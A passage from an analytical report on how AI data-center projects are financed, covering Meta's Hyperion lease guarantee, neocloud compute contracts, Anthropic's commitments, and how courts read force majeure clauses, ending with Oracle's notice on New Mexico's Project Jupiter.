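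Each judgment is reasonable on its own, but together they omit much of what Meta may owe. If Meta renews, it owes more rent, and if it leaves, it may owe money under the guarantee. Van Nieuwerburgh argues that one of these liabilities is certain to arise, so Meta's reported debt understates its commitments. "Certain" is slightly too strong, because Meta could leave and owe nothing if the campus were worth more than the threshold. In a weak market, though, Meta would be unlikely to avoid both costs.

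A separate accounting test keeps Beignet's debt off Meta's books. A company must include a venture like this one in its accounts if it controls the decisions that most affect the venture's results. Meta manages the construction and the property, but it concluded that the most important decisions are about finding new tenants and selling buildings, which it doesn't control. Those decisions matter only if Meta might really leave, so the accounting treatment is easier to justify the freer Meta is to go, even though lenders would like it to be committed for 20 years.

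Meta's auditor, EY, accepted this treatment but called the assessment "especially challenging" and flagged it as a critical audit matter, IFR reported. S&P and Moody's, the two largest rating agencies, disagreed about it. S&P, which Beignet had hired to analyze the deal, concluded that the debt could stay off Meta's balance sheet because Meta had enough freedom to leave. It also added nothing to Meta's debt for the guarantee, because an outside appraisal valued the campus well above the threshold. David Gonzales, a Moody's analyst, told IFR that the accounting for Hyperion didn't match the deal's expected economics, and Moody's said it might adjust its own debt figures for such deals. Moody's calculated that five hyperscalers had doubled their lease commitments to $969 billion in 2025, and that more than two-thirds of the total was not yet on their balance sheets.

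According to Van Nieuwerburgh, the greater benefit to Meta is a higher share price. Investors value Meta like a fast-growing software company, and they might value it less highly if it held as many assets and as much debt as an infrastructure company. Van Nieuwerburgh believes this benefit far outweighs the extra interest, but doesn't estimate its size.

### An insured exit that depends on one company

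Supporters of the design can argue that bondholders knew about the exit and charged for it. The bonds yield more than Meta's own, and Meta has promised to cover a fall in the value of the campus. Van Nieuwerburgh, who is critical of the accounting, still finds that the guarantee gives bondholders most of what a long lease would have.

In late 2025, Dayen warned in the magazine *The American Prospect* that data centers could become stranded assets and leave outside investors with the losses. This warning fits projects without a residual value guarantee much better than it fits Hyperion, where the guarantee puts the first loss from a fall in value on Meta. Dayen does not discuss the guarantee and attributes the confidence of Hyperion's investors to Meta's 20 percent stake.

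Schmedders makes a stronger case in Fortune (December 2026) by starting from the guarantee. Because it covers the sale of the campus, lenders depend on Meta both to stay as tenant and to pay if it leaves. Spreading their money across Hyperion and El Paso does little to reduce that risk, because a slump deep enough to make Meta leave one campus might make it leave both. Meta's thresholds at the two sites total about $41 billion.

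Meta could pay a great deal under the guarantee. It earned $26.8 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and held about $58 billion of marketable securities at the end of March. But it had also signed about $183 billion of leases that hadn't started and $238 billion of other contracts it couldn't cancel. S&P still rated Meta AA-, its fourth-highest grade, when it changed the outlook to negative in October. S&P expected Meta's debt to rise from about 0.1 times yearly earnings in 2025 to possibly more than 1.0 times in 2027, according to IANS's *S&P turns negative on Meta credit-rating outlook over AI spending concerns* (2026). Even that would be modest for a company of Meta's size. Meta seems very unlikely to fail to honor the guarantee in 2033, although it is harder to be confident about 2045.

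A fall in data-center values could hurt bondholders well before Meta failed to pay. The appraisal that S&P relies on would no longer be far above the threshold, and a guarantee payment might become probable. Meta would then have to record the payment as a liability, and S&P has said it could change how it counts the guarantee. If S&P downgraded Meta as a result, it would probably downgrade Beignet too, and the guarantee would have contributed to the lower rating of the bonds it protects.

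Schmedders also points out that investors can lose money without a default, because a cut in Meta's spending plans could lower the price of several kinds of AI debt at once. An investor who holds Hyperion bonds until 2049 can ignore such a fall if Meta keeps paying, but a fund that has to sell sooner would take the loss. The guarantee wouldn't cover that loss, because a lower bond price doesn't trigger a payment.

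The bonds rose above 110 cents on the dollar after the sale and had fallen back by October 2026, according to 杨's *报道：AI融资弄潮儿Pimco见好就收，砍半Meta和甲骨文债券仓位，躲过大跌*, which cites Bloomberg. The bond manager Pimco, whose funds had bought about $18 billion of them at a discount to the official price, sold about half its holding while prices were high. Schmedders attributes the later fall in AI bond prices to the volume of new debt, so the fall is weak evidence that investors had come to fear Meta's exit, which could not happen for another seven years.

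## Exit terms in compute contracts

Lenders to a neocloud rely on the fees that customers pay to use its chips, rather than on rent for a building as Hyperion's bondholders do, but these customers can have exit rights too. CoreWeave sells most of its computing on take-or-pay terms, so the customer owes the fee even if it leaves the chips idle. These contracts averaged about five years at the end of 2025, according to CoreWeave's *2025 Annual Report*, and CoreWeave funds its expansion mainly with debt backed by them.

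### What the customer has to pay for

Take-or-pay protects the seller if the customer needs less computing than it expected. It doesn't make the customer pay for computing that the seller has failed to deliver. The chips have to be running by an agreed date, and the customer usually tests them before it accepts them and starts paying. After that, the seller must keep them available for an agreed share of the time or give the customer credits. In simplified form:

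monthly payment = fee for the capacity accepted − credits for delays and outages − fees already paid in advance

A neocloud has to deliver its service every month for five years to earn its fee, while a landlord has done most of its work by the time the rent starts.

These conditions matter because, according to Clifford Chance's *Data Centres & AI Compute Infrastructure Insights 2026* (2026), lenders increasingly size chip loans to the revenue that a neocloud has under contract and give less weight to its finances or the chips' resale value. The law firm also expects contracts to specify how much computing the customer receives, for example by data processed or response speed. Customers could then better measure what they are buying, but neoclouds would have more commitments that they could fail to meet.

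### Microsoft's contracts with Nebius and IREN

Two neoclouds have published the main terms of large contracts with Microsoft. Nebius signed in September 2025 and IREN, a former bitcoin miner, signed in November.

| | Nebius | IREN |
|---|---|---|
| Site | Vineland, New Jersey | Childress, Texas |
| Value | About $17.4 billion through 2031 | About $9.7 billion through 2031 |
| Term | Five years | Five years on average |
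| Paid in advance | About $6.96 billion (40 percent) | 20 percent of each tranche (about $1.9 billion in all) |
| If delivery is late | Damages, then a right to cancel the late tranche | Delay credits, then a right to terminate |

Both companies deliver the chips in batches, or tranches. If Nebius misses a delivery date, it has a grace period and can also offer Microsoft chips at another location. If it can't, "Microsoft has the right to terminate that GPU Service" (one tranche of chips), according to Nebius' *Form 6-K* (2025). If the nine tranches were equal in size, losing one would cost Nebius about 11 percent of the contract. Microsoft can also cancel a tranche that falls short on uptime, according to The Energy Mag's *Microsoft Committed $7 Billion Upfront in Nebius AI Deal* (2026).

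IREN also gets time to fix a delay before Microsoft can terminate. But IREN's *Form 8-K* (2025) describes the termination right only in general terms, as applying if its subsidiary "fails to meet agreed delivery dates". It doesn't specify whether Microsoft could drop only the late tranche or the whole contract, which matters a great deal to a lender.

The Nebius contract has one unusual protection for creditors. Either company can normally end the contract if the other becomes insolvent, but not if the insolvent company is reorganizing under Chapter 11 of the US Bankruptcy Code, which lets a business keep operating while it restructures its debts. The reorganizing company can also transfer the contract to a solvent company. Nebius' lenders could therefore sell the chips together with the customer's contract, a package probably worth more to a buyer than the chips alone.

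IREN's filing also shows how a neocloud can owe its suppliers before it earns income from its customer. Its subsidiary agreed to buy about $5.8 billion of chips and related equipment from Dell, and owes Dell within 30 days of each shipment, but Microsoft's obligations begin only after it accepts delivery. If the installation went badly and Microsoft cancelled, IREN would still owe Dell, because the parent company has guaranteed the purchase unconditionally. IREN would own thousands of new chips and could rent them to someone else at the market price at the time.

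### How a late building can cost a neocloud its customer

A neocloud that rents its building has less control over delivery, and the deadlines in its lease and its customer contract may not match. Suppose its lease lets it leave only if the building is more than 180 days late, the limit in TeraWulf's leases to Fluidstack. The neocloud needs 90 days to install and test the chips, and it has promised them to its customer three months after the building is due, with a 60-day grace period.

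| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| January 1 | The building is due |
| April 1 | The chips are due |
| May 1 | The landlord hands over the building, 120 days late, and the lease begins |
| May 31 | The customer's grace period ends, and it may cancel |
| June 30 | The neocloud could have left the lease if the building were still unfinished |
| July 30 | The chips are ready |

The customer can cancel on May 31, two months before the chips are ready. The neocloud can't cancel the lease, because the landlord met the deadline in the lease with 60 days to spare. The neocloud still owes rent for the rest of the term and, if it has already borrowed to buy the chips, interest and principal on that loan.

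The neocloud may get delay credits from the landlord, like those in CoreWeave's Building 4 lease, but no compensation for lost business. The credits might cover a few months of rent, while the neocloud has lost five years of fees. The landlord's lenders are also exposed because, although the landlord kept to its contract and is still owed rent, its tenant has lost the customer whose payments would have covered that rent.

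A neocloud can reduce this risk by negotiating a later delivery date with its customer or an earlier right to exit its lease. Both are hard to get, since the customer wants its chips quickly and the landlord's lenders want the lease to last. Late chip deliveries can also cause delays. CoreWeave's customers require Nvidia chips, so it couldn't switch to another maker if Nvidia's were late. It also buys most components through individual orders, with no long-term guarantee of supply.

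CoreWeave had a delay of this kind in late 2025, when an outside developer fell behind on a data center. Fortune (2025) reported that the customer agreed to move the delivery dates and extend the contract, so CoreWeave kept the contract's full value. It still had to lower its revenue forecast for the year from $5.15–5.35 billion to $5.05–5.15 billion.

The customer had good reason to stay because computing capacity was scarce and would have been hard to replace. If chips were plentiful and prices were falling, the same customer could use the delay to cancel and sign a cheaper contract elsewhere. The case is therefore reassuring about delays during a shortage, but a lender can't infer much from it about a slump.

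### Customer contracts shorter than the lease and the loan

A customer may also leave when its contract expires. CoreWeave's leases at the North Dakota campus run for about 15 years, three times as long as its average customer contract. Building 3's lease totals $4 billion. If CoreWeave filled the building under a five-year customer contract and paid level rent, it would still owe about $2.7 billion when that contract ended.

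The neocloud would also need new chips by then. Clifford Chance puts the economic life of an AI chip at three to five years, so the neocloud may have to find a new customer and borrow again for new chips before it can keep paying for the building. Its old chips could still earn some revenue, but probably at much lower prices.

CoreWeave warns investors that, because many of its leases have fixed capacity, it could end up "leasing more capacity than is used and paid for by our customers" if it misjudges demand. It also expects to sign long-term power contracts for some new sites before it has customers for those sites.

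Chip loans create a smaller gap between loan and contract length, because lenders want their money back while the chips are still useful. Even so, one of CoreWeave's loans runs about two years longer than the average contract behind it. Nebius could face a wider gap in its core cloud business, where contracts with AI companies last only one to three years, according to an earnings call published by Stock Alarm. A chip loan of the same length would require very large repayments, and a longer loan would depend on renewals.

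### What Anthropic and SpaceX have committed to

The customers at the end of the chain have even less certain income. Anthropic's IPO prospectus, filed in October 2026, gave lenders a detailed view of one of the largest buyers of computing. By November, Anthropic's purchase and lease obligations had reached $900.9 billion, mostly for computing and supporting infrastructure, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Only $70.7 billion is due in the 12 months after September 2026. About half of the total is due before the end of 2030, and most of the rest between 2031 and 2045.

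Some of Anthropic's commitments are much firmer than others. Sean (2026) reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* that Anthropic must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion whether or not it uses the computing capacity. But it pays only as they deliver the capacity, so the three companies have to spend first.

Another $213.8 billion is conditional or terminable, according to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). These arrangements depend on suppliers obtaining financing, facilities or approvals, or include a right to terminate. Anthropic expects only $4.3 billion of the spending by the end of September 2027. A financing condition is awkward for a lender because the supplier needs the contract to get the loan, but needs the loan before the contract takes full effect. Similarly, under Nebius' contract with Microsoft, neither company's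 obligations began until Nebius confirmed that it had the money to build. The two sides can solve this by completing the loan and the contract together, but until they do, nobody owes the announced amount.

Anthropic also buys computing from SpaceX, which runs the Colossus data centers. SpaceX's prospectus, quoted in May by Willison (2026), lists a price of $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a lower price in May and June 2026. The 35 months at full price total about $44 billion. But the agreements "may be terminated by either party upon 90 days' notice", so once either company is free to give notice, SpaceX can be sure of only about three months of payments, or $3.75 billion at the full price.

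By November the two agreements had grown to about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery. Cape Fear Advisors reports that notice can be given from January 2027 on one and from March 2027 on the other. No lender could sensibly rely on those payments alone to repay several years of debt. SpaceX doesn't need lenders to do so, because it borrows on its own credit. A project company with one customer and no other income would have much more trouble with the same clause.

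Anthropic's customers have even more freedom. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that many can cut their use or leave with little or no notice, and that businesses that pay by usage provided about 80 percent of the company's $16.3 billion of revenue in the first half of 2026. In June, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of revenue still to come under signed contracts, about 15 percent of the $70.7 billion it owes in the year from October. "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly", the company told investors. It now offers discounts to customers who commit to fixed minimum spending over several years.

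Growth has so far made this mismatch easier to bear. Zinner (2026) calculates in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* that Anthropic spent about twice its revenue on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2025, but only 55 percent of it a year later. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company bases its plans on a growth scenario near the 10th percentile, meaning it expects to do better about nine times in ten. That is cautious if the forecast is right. Companies that sell computing to OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI developers also face the risk that their customers' forecasts will go wrong at the same time.

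Anthropic's prospects matter directly to lenders on projects that it has agreed to lease. At the end of June, its signed leases still waiting to begin came to roughly $321.4 billion, according to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026). Some of its power deals run for 20 years, while its chip leases run for five. Its suppliers' lenders could therefore rely on Anthropic to renew the chip leases or replace the chips three times before the power deals end.

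### Why a backlog is not the same as income

Oracle has reported a $664 billion backlog of signed but unfulfilled orders, which makes many years of its income look secure. If Oracle has yet to deliver nearly all of its $300 billion contract with OpenAI, that contract accounts for about 45 percent of the backlog.

Oracle can't bill OpenAI for computing until the data centers that lenders are financing are finished and have working chips, so a delay at a leased campus can reduce Oracle's income as well as the landlord's. Oracle can pay the rent from its other business if OpenAI's payments fall short, which makes it a much stronger tenant than a company whose only customer is OpenAI. But the $664 billion is a poor measure of Oracle's strength as a tenant, because so much of it comes from OpenAI, which has no investment-grade credit record.

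CoreWeave's revenue backlog was $66.8 billion at the end of 2025, about 13 times its revenue for the year. The company describes this total as "subject to the satisfaction of delivery and availability of service requirements". Of that, $60.7 billion was remaining performance obligations, a stricter accounting measure of the work still owed under signed contracts. US accounting rules generally exclude from this measure any period that the customer could cancel without a substantial penalty, but they don't exclude contracts that a customer could cancel because of a future delay.

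Many of those deliveries were still to come at the end of 2025, when CoreWeave had more than 850 megawatts of power running and about 3,100 megawatts under contract. Some commitments are also stated as "up to" an amount, such as Meta's $14.2 billion through 2031 and a $6.5 billion OpenAI order, so a lender would want to know the minimum commitment.

Backlog also measures revenue before costs. A neocloud has to pay for rent, power and staff before it pays interest, or the chips will stop working and the customer will stop paying. Fees due after a loan matures can't repay that loan, although they might help to refinance it. A creditor of one subsidiary usually has no claim on contracts that another subsidiary has already pledged to its own lenders.

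Adding up different companies' backlogs overstates the total even further, because some of the same money is counted twice. For example, OpenAI's payments to Oracle appear in Oracle's backlog, and Oracle's payments to its landlord appear in the announced value of the lease. If Oracle pays the rent with money from OpenAI, both figures include that money.

### Prepayments and investment-grade customers

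Neoclouds can reply that their best customers pay large sums before the chips are running. Microsoft's advance payments to IREN amount to about a third of what IREN owes Dell. If IREN used all of the advance to pay Dell, it would have to find another $3.9 billion and would still have $7.8 billion of fees to collect. The advance would raise the ratio of remaining fees to remaining cost from about 1.7 to about 2, though neither figure allows for power, staff or the building.

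Microsoft's advance to IREN makes the loan smaller, but it also reduces Microsoft's later payments, because IREN has to credit the advance against fees due after the second year of each tranche. On a five-year contract with level fees, that would reduce the cash coming in by a third from month 25. A lender would therefore be safer collecting more of the principal early than taking the same repayment every month.

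Nebius's $6.96 billion depends on deploying the chips and making them available, so Nebius did not receive it all at signing. According to The Energy Mag, Nebius held about $1.58 billion of deferred revenue from all customers at the end of 2025, mostly cash received for services it had yet to provide. It had delivered one of the nine tranches by then and delivered the second in February 2026. The advances reduce how much Nebius must borrow as it builds, but they offer less protection if construction stalls early.

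An investment-grade customer also makes repayment more likely, so CoreWeave's lenders will lend more against that customer's contract. Microsoft provided about 67 percent of CoreWeave's revenue in 2025. Lenders have little reason to doubt that Microsoft can pay for working chips, but its credit rating doesn't protect them if the chips are late and Microsoft has a right to cancel.

Prepayments and strong credit therefore help most where a neocloud has already delivered the chips, the customer can easily afford them, and the loan ends before the contract does. Lenders to IREN and Nebius would be in that position on each Microsoft tranche that has passed its tests, provided they schedule repayments to match the cash coming in. IREN also doesn't have to wait for a landlord, because it is building on its own campus, but it still has to finish the buildings on time.

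The protection is weaker for a neocloud that rents unfinished buildings and sells to unrated AI companies. Large customer prepayments can partly offset this. Nebius says customers on its one- to three-year deals pay 50 to 60 percent of the related capital spending upfront. A chip lender that finances the rest has a much smaller loan to recover, even if the customer doesn't renew.

Lenders to the landlord benefit less from the customer's advance, because the customer pays it to the neocloud, which usually spends it on chips. When a three-year customer contract ends, a landlord with a 15-year lease still needs 12 years of rent from a neocloud that may have lost the customer and spent the advance.

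## What a force majeure clause does and how courts read it

A developer or a neocloud can lose its customer if a building is late, but many contracts, including TeraWulf's leases, allow extra time if force majeure caused the delay. Whether a project keeps its tenant may therefore depend on whether a court treats a late permit or a missing transformer as force majeure.

Under US law, a company can claim force majeure only if its contract provides for it, and the contract's wording determines which events count and what relief follows. Either side may use the clause. Lenders usually benefit when a landlord uses it to gain time, because the lease survives, but they lose the income that repays them if a tenant uses it to withhold rent.

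Quinn Emanuel's *Force Majeure and the AI Data Center Buildout* (2026) explains how force majeure claims would work in data-center projects under New York and Delaware law. The firm labels the paper "Attorney Advertising" and earns fees from the disputes it predicts, so its forecast that these clauses will be central to coming litigation deserves some caution. Its account of the legal tests is easier to check because most of it rests on published decisions.

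### Does the clause cover the event?

The company asking for relief has to prove every part of its claim, first that the clause covers what happened. In the leading New York case, Kel Kim Corporation leased an empty supermarket in 1980 for a roller rink and promised to carry a set amount of liability insurance. Its insurer declined to renew the policy in January 1986, during a crisis in the insurance market, and Kel Kim couldn't find enough cover elsewhere. It argued that force majeure excused this failure.

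New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, held in *Kel Kim Corp. v. Central Markets, Inc.* (1987) that a force majeure clause ordinarily excuses a party only if it "specifically includes the event" that prevented performance. The tenant could not obtain the liability insurance its lease required, and the court ruled for the landlord. The lease's force majeure clause ended with "other similar causes", but the court limited those words to events of the same kind as the ones listed. The listed events involved interruptions to daily business, while the insurance protected the landlord's separate economic interests.

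This narrow reading can still protect data-center developers against the causes of delay that their contracts list. The clause in Kel Kim listed "inability to procure materials", "failure of utility service" and restrictive government rules, all of which can delay a data center. The rule mainly hurts companies that rely on a general phrase to cover what a short list leaves out.

A broader phrase can still cover an event that the clause doesn't list. In *JN Contemporary Art LLC v. Phillips Auctioneers LLC* (2022), the Second Circuit let an auction house end a contract because the Covid-19 pandemic and shutdown orders were "circumstances beyond our or your reasonable control". Loeb & Loeb's *Second Circuit Signals Broader Interpretation of Catchall Provisions* (2022) treats the decision as a shift, but the shift looks modest. The court also found that the pandemic resembled the listed events,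 such as natural disasters and terrorist attacks, because they all disrupt society on a large scale. A shortage of transformers would be harder to fit into that group.

Courts outside New York may read the same words differently. Quinn Emanuel reports that Delaware courts have been willing to enforce broad general phrases in contracts between sophisticated companies. CoreWeave's Building 4 lease follows the law of North Dakota, where the building stands, so a New York decision would not bind the court there.

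### Control, cause and foreseeability

Even a listed event doesn't help a company that could have prevented it. A developer that files a permit application six months late can't easily blame the agency for a late permit.

The event must also have caused the failure. Quinn Emanuel cites a case from Winter Storm Uri, which hit Texas in February 2021, in which a gas seller blamed government orders for its missed deliveries. The court rejected that explanation because the seller had moved the buyer down its delivery list hours before the orders came. Similarly, a contractor already 60 days behind on electrical work couldn't blame a later event for the whole delay.

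The clause's wording determines how closely the event must be linked to the failure to perform. Some clauses apply only if an event "prevents" performance, while others apply if it merely hinders or delays it. If a port closes but the contractor can bring the equipment in by another route at higher cost, the closure has hindered delivery without preventing it.

Some clauses also require that the event was unforeseeable, and courts disagree about whether to read that requirement into clauses that don't mention it. Companies list events because they can foresee them, so foreseeability should matter less for a listed event than for one covered only by a general phrase. It matters most when the parties knew about a specific threat before they signed. In a New York case, the gas companies Hartree and Vaquero had made an agreement with Winter Storm Uri specifically in mind, and the trial judge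 held that the storm could not be force majeure because it was a "known risk".

### Notice and efforts to limit the harm

A company can lose a valid force majeure claim by missing the deadline for giving notice, which contracts often set at 10 to 30 days. In one Delaware bankruptcy case, the court accepted that a force majeure event had occurred but refused an extension because the company had not followed the notice procedure.

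Sending a force majeure notice also carries risk. If the claim fails, a court may treat the notice as an announcement that the sender intends to break the contract. The other side can sometimes demand assurance that the sender will perform. A buyer of goods may also be able to cancel on learning of a long or indefinite delay, so a supplier that exaggerates a chip delay could give its customer grounds to cancel.

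The company must usually also try to work around the problem. For a data center, that could mean finding another transformer supplier, using temporary power or opening the halls that are ready. But this duty depends on what the company promised. In the Second Circuit case, the auction house later held a remote sale, but the court did not require it to offer the painting there, because the contract specified the May 2020 auction in New York.

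### Higher costs and lack of money

Higher cost or financial hardship alone does not excuse performance under New York law. In *Urban Archaeology Ltd. v. 207 E. 57th St. LLC* (2009), the Appellate Division, First Department, held that a lease clause covering "any cause whatsoever" except financial hardship did not excuse a tenant hurt by an economic downturn.

The rule applies even to extreme price increases. During Winter Storm Uri, ice stopped the turbines at two Texas wind farms, which then failed to deliver most of the power they had promised to a J.P. Morgan company for $30 and $35.45 per megawatt-hour. The price of replacement power rose to $9,000 per megawatt-hour, and the buyer billed the wind farms for more than $136 million. In *J.P. Morgan Ventures Energy Corp. v. Miami Wind I, LLC*, Reed (2022) ruled that neither the price nor the wind farms' shortage of cash was force majeure.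 The contracts also excluded "the loss or failure of Seller's supply" from force majeure.

Quinn Emanuel cites this decision for the rule on cost but doesn't mention that the buyer's motion failed. Reed refused to decide the case without a trial because the buyer had not shown that the wind farms could have obtained the power at all. A developer facing a transformer shortage would therefore want to prove that it couldn't get one in time at any price.

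Trouble with lenders is also a weak ground for claiming force majeure. Quinn Emanuel cites a 2025 federal decision in which the court found no force majeure when a company's dispute with its lenders interrupted its cash flow. A developer whose bank stopped funding construction would probably get no extra time from its tenant unless the lease provided for it.

### How the tests apply to data-center delays

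By March 2026, construction had been delayed at 71 US data centers and cancelled at 18, compared with 673 under construction, according to a presentation by the Gibson Dunn lawyers Casazza, Lauterbach and Craig (2026). Many of the delays may have had ordinary causes that no force majeure clause would excuse.

A refused or late permit may well qualify as force majeure if the clause lists government action. The draft *Lease Agreement* (2025) from Doña Ana County, New Mexico, has a broad list that includes moratoriums, slow inspections and delays in issuing permits for Project Jupiter, a planned data-center campus. The county would use this lease to give the project tax relief. The developer's lease to its tenant is a separate contract and may define force majeure differently. A developer may also have accepted some permit risk elsewhere in its lease, as the landlord at Building 4 did by promising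 to obtain all the permits it needs to meet its obligations. If an agency grants a permit with expensive conditions, the developer faces higher costs, which are much harder to use as an excuse for not performing.

In a force majeure clause, "failure of utility service" clearly describes a blackout, but a court reading the phrase narrowly might not extend it to a grid connection that the utility has yet to build. Doña Ana County's draft is safer for the developer because it covers the failure of power "to be delivered to the Project" by a utility. Quinn Emanuel recommends listing connection delays by name. The developer would still have to show that temporary or partial power was not a realistic alternative.

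Equipment shortages are harder to excuse. A federal court in New York enforced a clause that expressly covered "supplier delays", but Quinn Emanuel warns that a general reference to supply-chain disruption may not be enough. News reports described a global memory-chip shortage in December 2025, so a neocloud that signed a contract months later with a firm delivery date would struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen the shortage. If chips remained available at twice the price, the neocloud would also face the rule that higher costs alone generally do not excuse performance.

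Tariffs usually raise prices without stopping deliveries, so they are the weakest of these grounds for a claim unless the contract names them. In a dispute over solar materials, a Michigan court rejected a manufacturer's claim that a trade war between the US and China excused it from performing, because its real problem was that low prices had made its products unprofitable. An export ban is a stronger ground because no payment would make the delivery legal. A federal court in Texas did excuse a gas seller during Winter Storm Uri when replacement gas cost "totally disproportionate" amounts, so claims based on extreme costs may sometimes succeed outside New York. A price-adjustment clause would be more dependable for tariffs.

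Local opposition has blocked $18 billion of data-center projects and delayed another $46 billion in two years, according to an estimate that Casazza and colleagues cite. Protests alone rarely stop construction, but a court order can. Rosenberg & Estis (2022), a New York law firm, describes a case in which a temporary restraining order counted as a "governmental prohibition" and suspended a landlord's duties. In Virginia, an appeals court voided rezoning for as many as 37 data centers because Prince William County had not advertised the changes properly. A developer doesn't control a county's advertising, but if residents had already sued when the developer signed the lease, the tenant could argue that the developer knew the risk and should have allowed more time.

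### What relief the clause gives

A company that passes all these tests gets only the relief its contract provides. Extra time to deliver is the most useful relief for lenders, because it stops the tenant from cancelling or claiming delay credits too soon. The extra time is usually limited to the actual delay. At Building 4, for example, a flood that held up work for 40 days would justify 40 more days.

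Rent may start later even if the tenant never claims force majeure. CoreWeave owes no rent on a Building 4 hall until the landlord completes it, so extra time can keep the lease in force without producing any income. The project company receives the same rent later if the lease runs for a fixed number of years from opening, but loses the rent for the months of delay if the lease ends on a fixed calendar date. A guarantee that begins with the rent also starts late. Clifford Chance puts bonds with that kind of deferred support in its high-yield group because bondholders bear the construction risk until the guarantee begins.

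Suspending rent after the building has opened is more dangerous, because the project company may already depend on that rent to pay its debt. Some clauses could cancel the rent, so it would never reach the lenders. Others could postpone it, in which case it can still reach them but may arrive after debt payments are due.

The most severe relief is termination, which many leases allow only after a long delay. The contract in the Second Circuit case had no waiting period. The auction house had guaranteed the painting's owner at least $5 million, and the owner had borrowed $5 million against the painting. When the pandemic postponed the auction, the contract let the auction house terminate immediately and cancel the guarantee. The lender still had the painting as security but no longer had a guaranteed sale price equal to its loan.

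### Rent that stays due

Many contracts exclude payment duties from force majeure. The Building 4 lease also excludes duties that a party can fulfil by spending money, and gives "maintaining insurance" as an example, which is the duty Kel Kim failed to meet. The lease separately requires CoreWeave to pay rent "without any abatement, offset or deduction whatsoever", except where it provides otherwise. The exceptions include the delay credits and the rent reduction after a fire.

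Courts reached different results in pandemic rent cases, so a lender has good reason to want the exclusion in writing. Buchalter's *Mind the Gap No Rent Relief for The Gap in NY* (2024) describes a case in which the clothing retailer Gap stopped using its stores at a New York property after a government order closed them. Gap still owed the rent, largely because of the lease's force majeure clause. A Delaware court likewise held that a government shutdown of a mall did not excuse Regal Entertainment from paying rent. But according to Pillsbury, a bankruptcy court in Illinois partly accepted a restaurant company's argument that "governmental action" excused its rent, and reduced the amount it owed.

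Some leases go further and require the tenant to pay rent in all circumstances. Clifford Chance describes the rent from an absolute triple-net lease as "fixed, bond-like rent". If such a lease allows no reductions, the tenant must keep paying rent during a blackout or after a fire and seek any compensation separately.

Neither kind of clause necessarily makes a tenant pay for a building it hasn't received. Under an exclusion for payments, the tenant still owes rent that is already due, but a separate clause sets when rent becomes due. If that clause ties the first payment to completion, the tenant can decline to pay for a late building without invoking force majeure. If it sets a fixed date, the tenant needs another ground for waiting, such as the delay Oracle cited in its New Mexico notice.

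### When one contract gives relief and the next does not

A data-center project depends on a construction contract, supply contracts, a lease and a loan, and each may define force majeure differently. Suppose a project company has borrowed $1 billion at 6 percent, so it owes $5 million of interest a month, and a transformer shortage then delays the building by six months.

| Contract | Both the construction contract and the lease cover the shortage | Only the construction contract covers it |
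|---|---|---|
| Construction contract | The contractor gets six more months and owes no delay damages | The contractor gets six more months and owes no delay damages |
| Lease | The tenant must wait, and rent starts six months late | The tenant earns delay credits and may be able to cancel |
| Loan | $30 million of interest falls due | $30 million of interest falls due, possibly with no tenant |

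In the first case, the contracts match and the project company keeps its tenant, but it still has to find $30 million because the loan gives it no extra time. In the second, it also owes its tenant for a delay that it can't charge to the contractor.

The mismatch can be just as serious once the building is open. A project with Hyperion's cover ratio of 1.12 that owed its lenders $10 million a month would receive $11.2 million a month in rent. If its lease let the tenant suspend rent during a three-month power failure, the tenant could lawfully withhold $33.6 million while the project company still owed $30 million. To make those payments, the company would need to have saved its entire surplus for the previous 25 months.

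Courts won't necessarily extend relief from one contract to another, even when the same two companies signed both. In *Hartree Partners, LP v. Vaquero Permian Processing LLC*, Vaquero had a long-term contract to deliver gas to Hartree. As Winter Storm Uri approached, Vaquero agreed to pay Hartree to accept smaller deliveries for four days. It then claimed force majeure under the original contract and argued that it no longer owed the payment. A New York appeals court disagreed, treating the second agreement as independent because it required no physical delivery of gas, according to New York Appellate Digest (2024).

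A project company would have an even weaker argument against its bank, which never agreed to the lease's force majeure clause. Quinn Emanuel advises companies to compare the clauses in all their contracts, guarantees and insurance policies before signing. Companies also need to keep their notices consistent, because a developer that tells its tenant that the utility caused a delay will have trouble claiming damages from its contractor for the same days.

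## Oracle's force majeure notice in New Mexico

Oracle reportedly cannot cancel its lease at Project Jupiter, a data-center campus under construction in Doña Ana County, New Mexico. Its force majeure notice still alarmed lenders in autumn 2026 because it raised the possibility that a tenant could keep its lease but pay later. Neither Oracle nor the developer is known to have published the lease, so reporters have relied on unnamed sources for its terms.

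### The campus and its lenders

The 1,400-acre campus is central to Oracle's $300 billion computing contract with OpenAI, according to 钛媒体's *甲骨文180亿美元数据中心债务因地方反对而承压*. Wheatley (2026) reported in *Oracle issues 'force majeure' notice to developer of New Mexico data center* that its planned capacity is 2.45 gigawatts, somewhat more than Hyperion's, and its target date is 2028.

The developer is a unit of Blue Owl, whose funds also own most of Hyperion. Oracle will lease the campus and own the chips, which OpenAI will use, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico*. The project's lenders therefore have to rely mainly on the site and the lease. Epoch AI projects that by the end of 2028 the site will hold as much computing power as 5.1 million Nvidia H100 chips.

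About 20 banks agreed to lend roughly $18 billion in November 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Banks Lend $18 Billion for Oracle-Tied Data Center in New Mexico* (2025) named Sumitomo Mitsui, BNP Paribas, Goldman Sachs and MUFG as administrative agents, which manage the loan for the group. They planned to sell the debt on. The credit-news service Octus had reported that the financing would include bonds and probably earn an investment-grade rating.

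Blue Owl has about $3 billion of equity in the project, according to the unnamed source in Reuters' *Oracle triggers ‘force majeure’ on data centre project over power delays* (2026). If the loan and that equity were the only funding, debt would be about 86 percent of the total.

### How the power plan fell behind

Project Jupiter is supposed to generate its own electricity in a microgrid, a local power system that can run apart from the public grid. Bloom Energy fuel cells would produce the power from natural gas. A state law on microgrids made the plan possible. Critics complain that a last-minute amendment let the project make an "end run around public regulation", according to *How a law to allow microgrids made way for a massive data* (Guzmán, 2026).

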